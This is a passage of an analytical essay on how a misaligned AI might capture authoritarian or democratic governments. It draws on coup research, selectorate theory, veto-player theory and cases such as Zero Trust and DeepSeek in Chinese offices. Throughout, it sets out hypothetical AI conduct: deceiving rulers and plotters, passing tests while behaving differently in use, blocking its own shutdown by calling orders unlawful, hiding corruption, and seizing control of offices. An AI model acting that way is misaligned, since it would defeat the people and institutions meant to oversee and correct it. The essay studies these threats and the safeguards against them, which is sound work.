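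But counterbalancing protects the ruler from his services much more than it protects the state from the ruler. The services report to him separately, and he often discourages them from talking to each other, so they may have no safe way to compare strange orders. An AI that controlled the ruler would have his authority over the services and could use their rivalry as he did.

If an AI persuaded a ruler to dismiss everyone who questioned the AI, it could provoke the coup it was trying to prevent. Bove and Rivera, in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, argue that co-opting the elite lowers the risk of a coup, while repressing it raises the risk. An elected legislature, even under a dictator, should make coups less likely because it gives members of the ruling coalition a stake in the regime. Purges give them a reason to overthrow the ruler before they are removed themselves.

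### When the ruler no longer needs them

All of these checks depend on the ruler needing people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end that need. Today even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Their ability to refuse spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI could do all of this work, and its developers could make it loyal to a single person. A ruler with such a workforce could do without human supporters, even his closest ones.

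In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread discontent that the soldiers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. They had the guns, but they could not run the country while everybody else opposed them. With capable enough AI, he says, a regime might simply replace the people who refused to cooperate.

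The same argument applies to a coup whose plotters unknowingly rely on a misaligned AI. They would probably avoid a system that was obviously misaligned, as Forethought notes, so the AI would have to deceive them to be used. Once in power, the new ruler would have good reason to keep replacing unreliable humans with it, and by the time it turned on him, he would have dismissed the people who could have helped him.

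Tiberius needed several people's help to get rid of Sejanus. If a ruler had replaced his messengers, guard and police with an AI and later wanted to get rid of it, he would have to rely on that same AI to carry out the order.

In selectorate theory, the AI would then be the winning coalition, because the ruler could not stay in power without it. If only one supplier offered a capable system, he could not replace it either, and the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate it is drawn from (S) would each have one member. The theory was made for people who want money and privileges, so it cannot predict what an AI would do in that position, but it does explain why the position is dangerous for the ruler. Stalin could frighten his officials because he had thousands of candidates for each of their jobs, whereas a dictator with a single AI workforce would have nothing to replace it with.

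This argument is about future systems. As Forethought wrote in April 2025, it assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and persuasion, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. The argument also assumes that governments deploy these systems in key institutions. A dictator who fears his generals has a strong motive to deploy them, but he may fear the AI just as much.

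### Officials who can refuse

Democratic leaders also need people to carry out their orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving it. Enough lawmakers got in to vote 190 to 0 against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who did their duties passively.

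An automated military might take part in a coup that human soldiers would sit out. Davidson told AXRP that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect the same of their colleagues, which makes it hard for a president to use them in a coup. He said it might be completely legal under current law to program military robots simply to follow the commander in chief. For capture by an AI, whom the robots obey on paper matters less than whether the AI runs them, because an AI that has deceived a president may still be stopped by human soldiers who refuse orders, but it needs no one else's agreement if it also runs the robots.

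Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, makes a similar argument about civil servants, and it doesn't depend on robots. He told Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, that AI of the next three to five years could massively increase the president's control over the executive branch, even without superintelligence. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) places this within the long growth of presidential power that the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. described in 1973. The unitary executive theory holds that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president. But presidents appoint about 4,000 people to direct roughly two million civilian employees, and they cannot know what most of those employees are doing. Rozenshtein thinks the real constraint on presidential power "has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in DiNapoli 2026). An AI that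 read every draft rule and checked it against the president's wishes would weaken that constraint.

Control of this kind is one of five mechanisms Rozenshtein describes. The others, according to an abstract of his paper published by the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), are new emergency powers for AI-related crises, near-perfect automated enforcement of the law, AI-driven propaganda and weaker oversight of national security. Rozenshtein writes about the president, but the same control would also help a misaligned AI. Two million employees are hard to control because each of them may misunderstand, delay or object. If a single system drafted their instructions and checked their work for the president, an AI that controlled the system would face far fewer objections, and the president would see only what it reported to him.

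O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, predict that "AI will come for the federal workforce" under this administration or a future one. Even without mass dismissals, a department could lose most of its ability to refuse orders if its employees no longer saw enough of a case to tell that something was wrong with it.

### States that can do without their citizens

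*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from officials to the whole population. It describes a state in which humans remain sovereign in name while AI systems do much of the work of carrying out the law. Citizens find the government's decisions harder to understand and criticise. They can question a human official, but may need more AI to review an AI's reasoning. The state also needs its citizens less, and AI gives its security services an unprecedented ability to predict and prevent unrest. All this can happen without any AI seizing power, but if a misaligned AI then sought power, people could do little to stop it by refusing to cooperate.

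This argument draws on a comparison with rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. Their governments spend much of the oil money on their citizens while giving them little say over it, which seems closer to the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The remedy in *Token Taxes*, a tax on the use of AI, is also slightly odd because it would give governments the kind of revenue the paper warns about. The paper answers that governments should pass the tax early, while they still have a reason to care what citizens want.

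There is better evidence that the source of a government's income affects how its leaders treat citizens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, studied how leaders respond to the threat of revolution. Some appease potential rebels with more public goods, while others restrict the freedoms that help people organise. Leaders are more likely to restrict these freedoms when their revenue needs little work from citizens, as with oil rents.

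Oil doesn't always undo a democracy. Norway was one long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Venezuela combined oil wealth with elected governments for four decades before it slid into authoritarian rule. These cases suggest that democratic institutions can survive, at least for a long time, when citizens lose one source of leverage over their government. But neither government could do without its citizens altogether. Norwegians went on paying income tax and serving in the army, and Venezuela's oil company needed its engineers.

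### Law-following AI, several suppliers and partial automation

The most direct safeguard is the one Forethought recommends, which is to train AI workers to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, as a good civil servant would. Such training would have been useful in Seoul. But following the law is hard in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what the law is. In one scenario in Forethought's report, the military trains a system to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. The training would achieve even less in a dictatorship, where the ruler can usually change the law and has little reason to buy a system that refuses his orders.

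Another weakness of law-following AI as a protection against capture is that it depends on successful training, and a deceptively misaligned system has only appeared to learn what its developers wanted. Such a system could even exploit its right to refuse. It could block a shutdown by claiming that the order was unlawful, and officials might need weeks to establish that it wasn't. Forethought recommends audits for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that autonomous weapons have remote off-switches that humans control and that don't depend on the AI's own judgement. The off-switches seem the better safeguard here, because they would still work if the AI's reasons for refusing were false.

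Buying from several suppliers deals more directly with misalignment. If three companies provide a country's military AI and one company's systems turn on the government, the other two companies' systems can resist, much as the army resisted Beria. Forethought adds the condition that the companies must not all have used the same AI to design their products. Suppliers can also refuse a government's demands themselves. In 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over rules for the government's use of AI. A federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March (O'Keefe 2026, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*). In a country without independent courts, a company in that position would probably have given in.

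Full automation of government is a long way off, and most of the people who could refuse an order still have their jobs. The US government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI as of 13 April 2026, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. This count is a poor measure of the danger, because a use could be a translation tool or a program that decides who gets a pension.

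However, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could stop the rest of the army from intervening. Davidson told AXRP that plotters try to convince every unit that all the others have already accepted the new government, which is why they seize radio stations. He said it would be enough for 10 percent of a military's AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters if the other 90 percent did nothing in a crisis. A misaligned AI could use the same trick. Partial automation is therefore reassuring only if humans still hold the key posts, such as guarding the leader, running communications and controlling the power supply to data centres.

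### Do the two kinds of regime become more alike?

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, argues that they would, mainly because democracies would come to resemble dictatorships. Rulers gave ordinary people the vote partly because they needed them. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when states wanted soldiers and taxes, and industry wanted educated workers. Automation would reduce each of these needs, and elites might come to see elections as a cost without a benefit. Von Knebel admits that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data. The argument also explains why elites granted the vote better than it explains why they would be able to take it back.

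Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, find that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat to them and become more autocratic when the elite is. If AI made mass protest easy to predict and suppress, the elite would be the greater threat in more countries, and more leaders would have a reason to narrow the group whose support they need.

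Authoritarian and democratic governments would become most alike in how they carry out decisions. If an AI does the work of the police and the ministries, a dictator and a prime minister both depend on it, and it has few people to persuade under either government. The two would still differ in how leaders gain and lose office, because automating a ministry does not by itself take away anyone's vote. But an election removes a government only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers obey the winner, and an AI that had replaced those officials and soldiers could let people vote and ignore the result.

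One advantage democracies have over dictatorships is that people other than the leader can help decide what to automate. O'Keefe proposes requiring the US executive branch to get approval from Congress before deploying advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. For example, a legislature could refuse to let the president automate the election commission or the presidential guard. In a personalist regime, the ruler makes that decision himself, and the people he would replace are the ones most likely to overthrow him.

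## Whether authoritarian rulers' distrust of AI protects them

Most of the ways a ruler can distrust AI would do little to stop it from capturing his government. Still, a ruler who decides for himself what to automate may refuse to use AI because he distrusts it. In Harari's story about the Chinese Communist Party, for example, the algorithm would never choose any officials if the leaders did not trust it.

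### Wrong answers, suspect suppliers and lost power

A ruler may distrust an AI because he expects it to make mistakes or say things the regime forbids. He would then have people check its output and keep it away from decisions where an error would do serious harm. These precautions prevent a lot of harm from unreliable software, but they would only slow down a capable misaligned AI, which could earn his trust by being right for years. The checks would also tend to lapse, since few offices will keep paying officials to check a system that has been right a thousand times.

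A ruler who distrusts an AI's supplier worries that the company or country behind it has built in a back door, collects the data or could cut off the service, so he buys from a domestic company or runs the model on his own servers. That can stop foreign spying, but it does little about misalignment, because a domestic model trained in much the same way as a foreign one could end up with the same unintended goals. Capture might even become easier if the ruler ordered every ministry to use a single national model.

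A ruler may distrust AI because he fears losing power to it, either because it could act against him or because he could no longer govern without it. He would then keep officials who can still do the work by hand, refuse to connect the AI to the payroll or to weapons, and perhaps have a rival system check it. Only this kind of distrust is aimed at capture by the AI. It also requires the greatest sacrifice, because the ruler has to give up much of what makes the AI useful.

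A ruler can distrust an AI's supplier without distrusting the AI itself. A president who bans an American chatbot because he distrusts its supplier, and then lets a domestic model run his police, is no safer from capture by a misaligned AI.

### Advisers that cannot be frightened

In *Nexus*, Harari writes that if a chatbot told a rude joke about Putin, Russia's security service couldn't imprison it or threaten its family. He also expects dictatorships to have trouble teaching an AI what they really want. For example, the Russian constitution promises freedom of speech, and Russian adults know not to rely on it, but engineers would have to teach this to an AI.

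Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, makes a similar argument from legal theory. Authoritarian states control people through the threat of punishment, but they cannot put an AI agent on trial or force it to confess, and the agent might copy itself or move to a computer abroad. They also cannot rely on its loyalty, honour or willingness to sacrifice, because an AI can only imitate these qualities. Veitch adds that many of these regimes justify their rule by economic growth, so they will want the productivity that AI promises, and will then have to deal with citizens whose labour has lost its value.

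These are good reasons for a dictator to distrust AI, but they aren't evidence that dictators do. Veitch expects that, for now, authoritarian regimes will try to align AI with their values rather than distrust it, and will discover the limits of this later. He thinks AI will make them less secure in the long run.

A ruler also has powers over an AI that he lacks over a general. He can have engineers retrain it, restore an earlier version or delete it. Before giving it a job, he can test it in a thousand simulated conspiracies to see whether it joins any. But the tests only help if the AI behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use.

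### Why dictators hire mediocre viziers

Dictators seem to avoid very able subordinates. Stalin executed Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, one of his best military thinkers, in 1937. He kept Kliment Voroshilov, who was loyal but of modest ability, as defence commissar until 1940, when he replaced him because of the Red Army's poor performance against Finland.

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained this pattern in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which the political scientist Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. A vizier is a close subordinate whom the ruler's enemies may try to recruit. A competent vizier is better at judging whether a plot would succeed. The ruler wants that judgement for his own protection, but the vizier can also use it to work out when he would gain from betrayal.

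For example, suppose that 30 percent of plots succeed. An adviser who joins a successful plot gains 10, one who joins a failed plot loses 10, and one who stays loyal gets 0. If the adviser knows only the average, joining is worth

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4,

so he stays loyal every time. If he can tell in advance which plots will succeed, he joins those and no others. He betrays the ruler in 30 percent of cases and gains 10 each time. The clever adviser may be better at everything else, but a ruler who expects a lot of plots will probably prefer the other one.

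The size of the punishment also matters. If the adviser lost only 2 when a plot failed, joining blindly would be worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, and even the adviser who knew only the average would join every plot. Harari's and Veitch's point about punishment applies here. An AI with copies elsewhere might lose little by being caught, but an AI that could pursue its goal only from inside the palace might lose everything if the ruler shut it down, so it would have reason to be very careful. Nobody knows how large a loss to put into the formula for an AI.

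*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the model's authors, calls it a "toy model" of a kind that is often impractical for precise forecasts. Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a newer model in which the dictator's right-hand man can try to take his place through a palace or military coup. That is closer to capture by an AI than a model in which outsiders recruit an adviser.

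The viziers model seems to imply that a dictator would choose a weak AI system over a strong one, but only if he believed that the AI could plot. If he thinks of it as a tool, it looks like a way out of the trade-off, since it offers a first-rate minister's judgement without the minister's ambitions, relatives or friends in the army. His fear of capable subordinates would then give him a reason to buy a strong system, and he would have to rely on the mediocre people he had hired out of that fear to notice if something was wrong with it.

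### Who switched off Zero Trust?

Several local governments shut down the Chinese anti-corruption AI system Zero Trust, but this is weaker evidence that distrust protects a regime than it first appears. Chen reports in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* that the system had met resistance from government officials, the people it was built to watch. Its researchers had expected this, so they ran the trial in fairly poor and isolated places, far from the centres of power, to avoid provoking bureaucrats on a large scale.

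A disciplinary official in Xiushui county told Chen that no government officials were willing to supply the data, though "they usually comply with a bit of pressure". Others objected that no law authorised a computer to search sensitive databases. Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, switched the system off. None of the local authorities Chen contacted would comment. Zhang Yi, a disciplinary official in Ningxiang, said his agency was one of the few still using the system and was under enormous pressure. He treated the system's results only as a reference.

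So the officials had more to fear from Zero Trust when it worked than when it failed, and their resistance doesn't fit any of the three kinds of distrust a ruler might have. Xi Jinping, meanwhile, was urging the government to use more AI. The officials' resistance limited what an AI could do, and it might also limit a misaligned AI that threatened them, but they would have resisted an AI that covered up their embezzlement much less.

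China's social credit system is a set of schemes for rating how trustworthy people and companies are. The Wire China (2023) reported that it had nearly stalled because local governments ran into incompatible data, inconsistent standards and bureaucratic resistance. Some local pilots also strayed so far from the original idea that Beijing had to restrain them. An AI trying to control China through such a system would have struggled to get departments to share their databases.

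The central government kept using AI to catch corrupt officials after Zero Trust. In January 2025, an anti-corruption agency in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, who administered state-owned assets, after an AI system flagged the bidding for several public projects. A court later sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for taking bribes. OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026) describes several verified cases of bribery and bid rigging that came to light through the system's alerts. Kam (2025) says in *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* that tools such as the Chinese language model DeepSeek are making the wider campaign more efficient but also raise ethical concerns.

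In early 2026 eight Chinese central agencies issued guidelines telling officials to use AI throughout public bidding. According to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, the systems should flag irregular documents, supervise review committees' decisions and reason in a "human-like" way to produce recommendations. People still investigate the leads, but Wang Rongfei, who works for a local anti-corruption agency, said on state television that there are too many bids for his colleagues to look at every project. If they investigate mainly the projects the AI flags, a misaligned system could protect a corrupt official, or an official useful to it, by not flagging him, without anyone having to follow a bad recommendation.

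### Chinese officers' doubts about military AI

Chinese military experts are more openly worried about whether AI works. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The experts who wrote them doubted that China could easily collect good military data, protect its systems from cyberattack or build AI that commanders could trust. The lack of data is hard to fix quickly because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

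The officers' doubts are mostly about an AI's answers, and don't show that they expect it to seize power. These doubts might keep AI away from important military decisions for some years, but they should weaken as the technology improves, perhaps with a delay. Horowitz (2026) describes how people can be overconfident in a technology before it is reliable, and how their trust can later lag behind what it can do, creating "trust gaps". A trust gap could happen to protect a government from a misaligned AI for a while.

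The doubts haven't kept AI out of the Chinese armed forces. In 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could carry out support missions on its own.

Chinese leaders also have doubts about their officers. For years the military's newspapers have repeated the "five incapables", a criticism that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Leaders who believe this might accept an AI with serious flaws if it seemed better than their commanders.

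### Machines in place of disloyal soldiers

Rulers who fear disloyal soldiers have another reason to automate. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could keep control of them. They think this could especially appeal to a regime that fears a coup or other interference by its military elite. A nuclear force normally needs officers to guard the weapons, pass on orders and launch them, and any of these officers might refuse or join a plot.

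The same reasoning applies to the police. A ruler who fears that his riot police will side with protesters could replace many of the officers with robots. Even if each robot needed a remote operator, the operators could all work in a single building, where a few armed loyalists could watch them.

This argument reverses the objection to Harari. To give an AI a job, a paranoid ruler only has to trust it more than he trusts the colonel who would otherwise do it, and some dictators have trusted their officers very little. He may also underestimate the danger from the AI, because he knows from history and experience how colonels betray rulers, whereas no ruler has yet lost power to an AI.

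The evidence for the argument is weaker than its logic. Horowitz and colleagues offered it as a possibility and gave at least as much weight to another motive, the fear that an enemy's first strike would destroy a country's ability to retaliate. They also wrote that the machine learning of the time was too immature for nuclear operations and that cautious bureaucracies would probably not be the first to adopt it. In an earlier essay, *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Horowitz (2016) found it difficult to imagine militaries trusting algorithms enough to let them plan whole operations. He was writing about militaries in general, so this doesn't show that autocracies are any more careful than democracies.

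The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in the early 1980s. Its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they gave the order to retaliate, and Soviet engineers considered a fully automatic launch system. The version that went into service, called Perimeter, automated most of the process but left the last step to a small group of duty officers in a deep bunker, even though the government had a strong motive to remove them. However, the technology was much cruder than today's AI and a mistake could have started a nuclear war, so replacing a few hundred riot police would be a much less frightening decision.

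### AI in cabinets, boardrooms and district offices

Dictators' distrust does not seem to keep AI away from power, since several have publicly brought it into the work of their most senior officials. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies. Its tasks would include analysing decisions immediately and giving technical advice. In April 2025 the government had approved a plan to use AI to help draft and revise its laws.

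Kazakhstan went further, at least formally, in October 2025, when its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a voting seat on its board. The fund holds the state's shares in companies such as the national railway and the largest uranium producer. But SKAI has one vote among several, and the government still owns the fund.

Both announcements also advertised the governments as modern, and we can't infer much about an AI's influence from its official seat. Ministers can ignore an AI that sits in the cabinet, or copy a chatbot's advice into every speech without telling anyone. The UAE cabinet's AI adviser has no vote, which would be a sensible precaution against its taking command if ministers kept judging its advice for themselves. In September 2025 Albania, which holds competitive elections, also gave an AI an official post, naming a system called Diella as a minister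 responsible for public procurement.

In China, AI has spread at lower levels of government. During the pandemic, local authorities were already using AI systems known as "city brains" to monitor disease controls and illegal gatherings. In *Across China, AI ‘city brains’ are changing how the government runs*, Chen describes the headquarters of Linshu county, where a wall-sized screen shows information on 600,000 residents. From there the county's chief official can view footage from any of 10,838 surveillance cameras, as well as government records and residents' complaints.

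In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek's language models to handle tasks such as formatting documents and sorting residents' requests. Other cities announced their own DeepSeek systems within weeks. Futian's rules gave each AI employee a human guardian who is responsible for its work. This is probably a useful precaution against wrong answers, but it will be less useful when the guardian supervises an AI because he can no longer keep up with the work himself, since he then has no independent idea of what the result should be.

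DeepSeek's Chinese origin had a lot to do with how quickly it was adopted. Chinese authorities are very wary of foreign technology. In September 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they had told officials at central government agencies not to use iPhones for work, although the foreign ministry said that China had issued no regulation against buying them. DeepSeek offered a capable model without that worry, and local governments rushed to install it.

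Democracies distrust AI suppliers too. In February 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices, and Taiwan kept it out of public offices. The Pentagon has even had a dispute with Anthropic, a domestic supplier. The UAE, an authoritarian state, was willing to work with a foreign supplier, and in May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi. Whether a government trusts a supplier seems to depend more on its alliances and its own technology industry than on how it chooses its rulers.

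### What a ruler's AI learns from frightened people

Some scholars think that AI could weaken dictatorships in another way, by giving their rulers a less accurate picture of the world. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace treat governments as systems that try a policy and then look for signs of whether it worked. In a democracy, elections, protests and newspapers provide these signs, though they are often noisy. Dictators suppress them, so they have to rely on statistics, informers and now machine learning, which depends on data from people who are afraid to tell the truth.

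Suppose the police train a system on arrest records to identify likely dissidents. If they have mostly arrested members of one minority, the system will flag members of that minority more often, officers will arrest more of them, and those arrests will go into the next round of training. The same thing happens with predictive policing in democracies, but the people affected there have some chance of challenging it in public, whereas in a dictatorship complaining about the system may itself look like dissent.

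Officials distort data too. Xi presented his campaign against rural poverty as a triumph of modern technology. Farrell and colleagues note that he later acknowledged that officials had sometimes moved people from their rural homes into city apartments to improve the figures. A model trained on those figures would have learned that the policy worked.

In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression teaches people to hide their opinions, which leaves an AI used for censorship with fewer examples of dissent to learn from. More repression therefore makes the AI worse at recognising dissent, and this weakness matters most in a crisis, when people suddenly write what they think. In an earlier paper, Yang and Margaret Roberts compared language models trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia subject to government censorship, with models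 trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia. The Baidu models associated democracy with more negative words. Today's large models also train on a lot of foreign text, which may fill in what a censored encyclopedia leaves out, but foreign websites don't have accurate figures for local conditions, such as how many households in a remote county are poor.

Most of this leads a state to make mistakes without making it easier to capture. If a ruler invades a neighbour because his AI gave him a wrong estimate of public opinion, he has made a terrible decision, but it is still his own. The AI has gained no power over him, and a failure that large may well turn him against the system.

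Officials' fear of a ruler makes capture easier in one respect, because it takes away his means of checking what an AI tells him. For example, an AI might falsely report a good harvest in three provinces whose governors know the truth. If each governor has a 50 percent chance of contradicting the report, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. If fear reduces each governor's chance to 5 percent, the chance that at least one contradicts it falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. This assumes that the governors decide independently. If they are all influenced by what happened to the last person who brought bad news, the chance would probably be lower still.

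Dishonest officials also make the AI look better by comparison. A ruler whose governors all lie to him could reasonably prefer a system that checks their claims against satellite images, as Zero Trust could do with village roads. If the system is accurate for five years, he may stop asking the governors. It could then deceive him about the few things that affected its goals, and he would blame any mismatch on the governors' lies.

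Bad data would also hinder the AI. To capture a government, it would need to know who actually controls the garrison and which officials would obey a strange order, and people in a dictatorship hide both. It might misjudge a general as badly as the ruler does. Distorted data makes a captured ruler less likely to discover his mistake, but it's less clear that it makes him easier to capture.

### Which distrust rulers actually show

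Authoritarian governments distrust AI's answers. Since August 2023 China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and companies train their models to avoid forbidden subjects. These rules cover what a model says to citizens. A misaligned AI that wanted to stay in use could easily avoid the subject of Tiananmen Square, and officials would learn nothing about its goals from seeing it pass such a test. At least in China, officials also distrust foreign suppliers, but they have responded by choosing domestic models rather than by using AI less.

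Evidence that rulers fear losing power to an AI is harder to find, but some exists. In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that lists a future risk of AI acquiring outside resources, replicating itself and trying to seize control from humans. Chinese officials are therefore familiar with the idea, but the document is guidance, and a few months later the same state was installing DeepSeek in its district offices.

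China has made a firmer commitment about nuclear weapons. Horowitz notes that it has joined France, the United Kingdom and the United States in stating that it will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear use. Three of those four countries are democracies, so this restraint probably comes more from the nature of the weapons than from a dictator's distrust of AI. The commitment also covers only a tiny part of what a government does. An AI that prepared intelligence summaries or personnel files could gain a lot of influence without having any part in launch decisions.

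On this evidence, distrust protects authoritarian rulers from bad software and foreign spies much better than from capture. The main caveat is that rulers may keep some precautions secret. The UAE and Kazakhstan had good reason to publicise their new advisers, but a dictator who had forbidden his bodyguards to use AI would have no reason to announce it. The public record therefore probably makes autocrats look more trusting of AI than they are.

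## Why many separate offices can be a barrier or a set of openings

When an AI deceives a dictator who decides everything himself, nobody else has the authority to refuse. Most democracies divide that authority among several bodies, which should make it harder for an AI to take command of the state but may also make it easier for the AI to stop the state from acting.

### Madison's condition

James Madison argued in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that written limits alone would not keep the branches of the US government separate. Each branch also needed the legal means to resist the others, and members with personal reasons to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote. For example, a senator who enjoys his power will defend the Senate's power.

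This works only if the branches are independent. Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing those of the others, and not to depend on them for their pay. Ideally, the people would choose the members of every branch, through channels "having no communication whatever with one another". He accepted some exceptions, mainly for judges, who need special qualifications and whose permanent tenure soon frees them from whoever appointed them.

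An AI could break Madison's condition without anyone changing the constitution. Suppose the president's staff, the researchers in both chambers of the legislature and the supreme court's clerks all use the same AI model to summarise documents. The offices would still have separate members and budgets, but they would get much of their information from one source. Madison also relied on rival interests, and a copy of an AI model would probably not acquire interests opposed to the president's just because it worked in the Senate.

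The condition about pay already fails in one part of US technology policy. The government relies on outside assessors to verify cloud computing companies' security claims, but Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, reports that the companies pay these assessors. An assessor who fails a big customer may lose that customer, so the check is weaker than it appears.

### Veto players

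The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a similar idea into a theory that covers all political systems. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Constitutions create some veto players, such as the US president and the two chambers of Congress. Others are parties whose support a coalition government needs. In general, policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their views are further apart.

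For example, suppose a country spends $100 million a year on AI for its police, and each veto player accepts a new budget only if it is closer than the current one to the figure that player prefers. A president who prefers $150 million would accept anything between $100 million and $200 million. If a legislature that prefers $110 million must also agree, it will accept nothing above $120 million. A second chamber that prefers $130 million makes no difference, because it would accept every budget that the other two accept. Tsebelis says that the others "absorb" such a player. But a coalition partner that prefers $90 million would reject any increase, and the budget would stay at $100 million because the others would reject any cut.

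Suppose an AI has $100 million and wants $190 million. If the president decides alone, the AI needs only his agreement. If the legislature must also agree, the AI has to change the legislature's mind too. But if the AI only wants to keep its $100 million and everyone else wants to cut it, one friendly veto player is enough to block the cut. Having many veto players therefore makes it harder for an AI to get changes it wants and easier for it to block changes it opposes.

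They also reduce what an AI could gain just by drafting proposals. A drafter can pick the budget it likes best among those the approvers would accept. It can choose anything up to $200 million if only the president must approve, but only up to $120 million if the legislature must approve too. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) argues more generally that controlling the agenda matters less where policy is harder to change. A misaligned AI that wrote a dictator's decrees could therefore get a lot of what it wanted while he approved every one.

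The European Union once reduced the number of governments that had to agree. Until 1987, its Council of Ministers mostly acted by unanimity, so each government was a veto player. The Single European Act then let a large majority decide many questions. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The new rule was not the only cause, because the governments also wanted a single market.

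The number of veto players doesn't depend on whether a country is democratic. Tsebelis counts many in the United States and Italy but only one in the United Kingdom and Greece, because a single party usually governs in those two countries. By that count, an AI that controlled the leadership of Britain's governing party would face no more vetoes than one that controlled a dictator, although British voters could still remove the party.

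### Vetoes protect whatever is already there

Whether having many veto players is good depends on whether one likes the status quo, so Tsebelis doesn't take a position. Their effect on capture by an AI therefore depends on whether the AI already has control. If giving an AI control of a ministry's payments would take a new law, any veto player could block it, but if the AI already has that control and removing it would take a new law, any veto player could block the removal.

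Governments often install AI through ordinary purchasing, which few bodies can veto, but more bodies may be able to veto its removal. The US government's dispute with Anthropic was a similar case. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service briefing by Harris and Cho, describes how President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using the company's technology. The General Services Administration removed Anthropic from USAi, a platform that offers AI models to agencies, and restored it after an injunction Anthropic won in March blocked the order.

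Nothing suggests that an AI influenced the judge, who later ruled that the Defense Department had violated the company's constitutional rights. In September a different court upheld a separate designation that lets the department remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. But for most of the government, one judge was enough to stop the president from removing an AI supplier, so an AI that wanted to stay in place would need the help of only one judge.

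A government can sometimes get around a veto. When President Mitterrand of France refused to sign a right-wing government's ordinances, the government passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. An AI that controlled Mitterrand could have delayed the measures but not stopped them.

Having many veto players could also give an AI limited control over policy. Tsebelis expects civil servants and judges to be more independent where legislators struggle to agree, because those legislators will also struggle to overrule an agency. An AI that had captured one agency might then set that agency's policy for years.

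### Five offices and one ruler

Suppose a democracy has five offices: a presidency, two legislative chambers, a supreme court and a civil service. An AI tries to capture each office, with a 0.3 probability of success for each. Suppose also that the outcomes are independent, so capturing one office doesn't change the AI's chance of capturing another.

If the AI needs all five, its chance is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. If it needs only one, its chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If any three are enough, we add up the chances of capturing exactly three, four and five:

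10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163, or about 16 percent.

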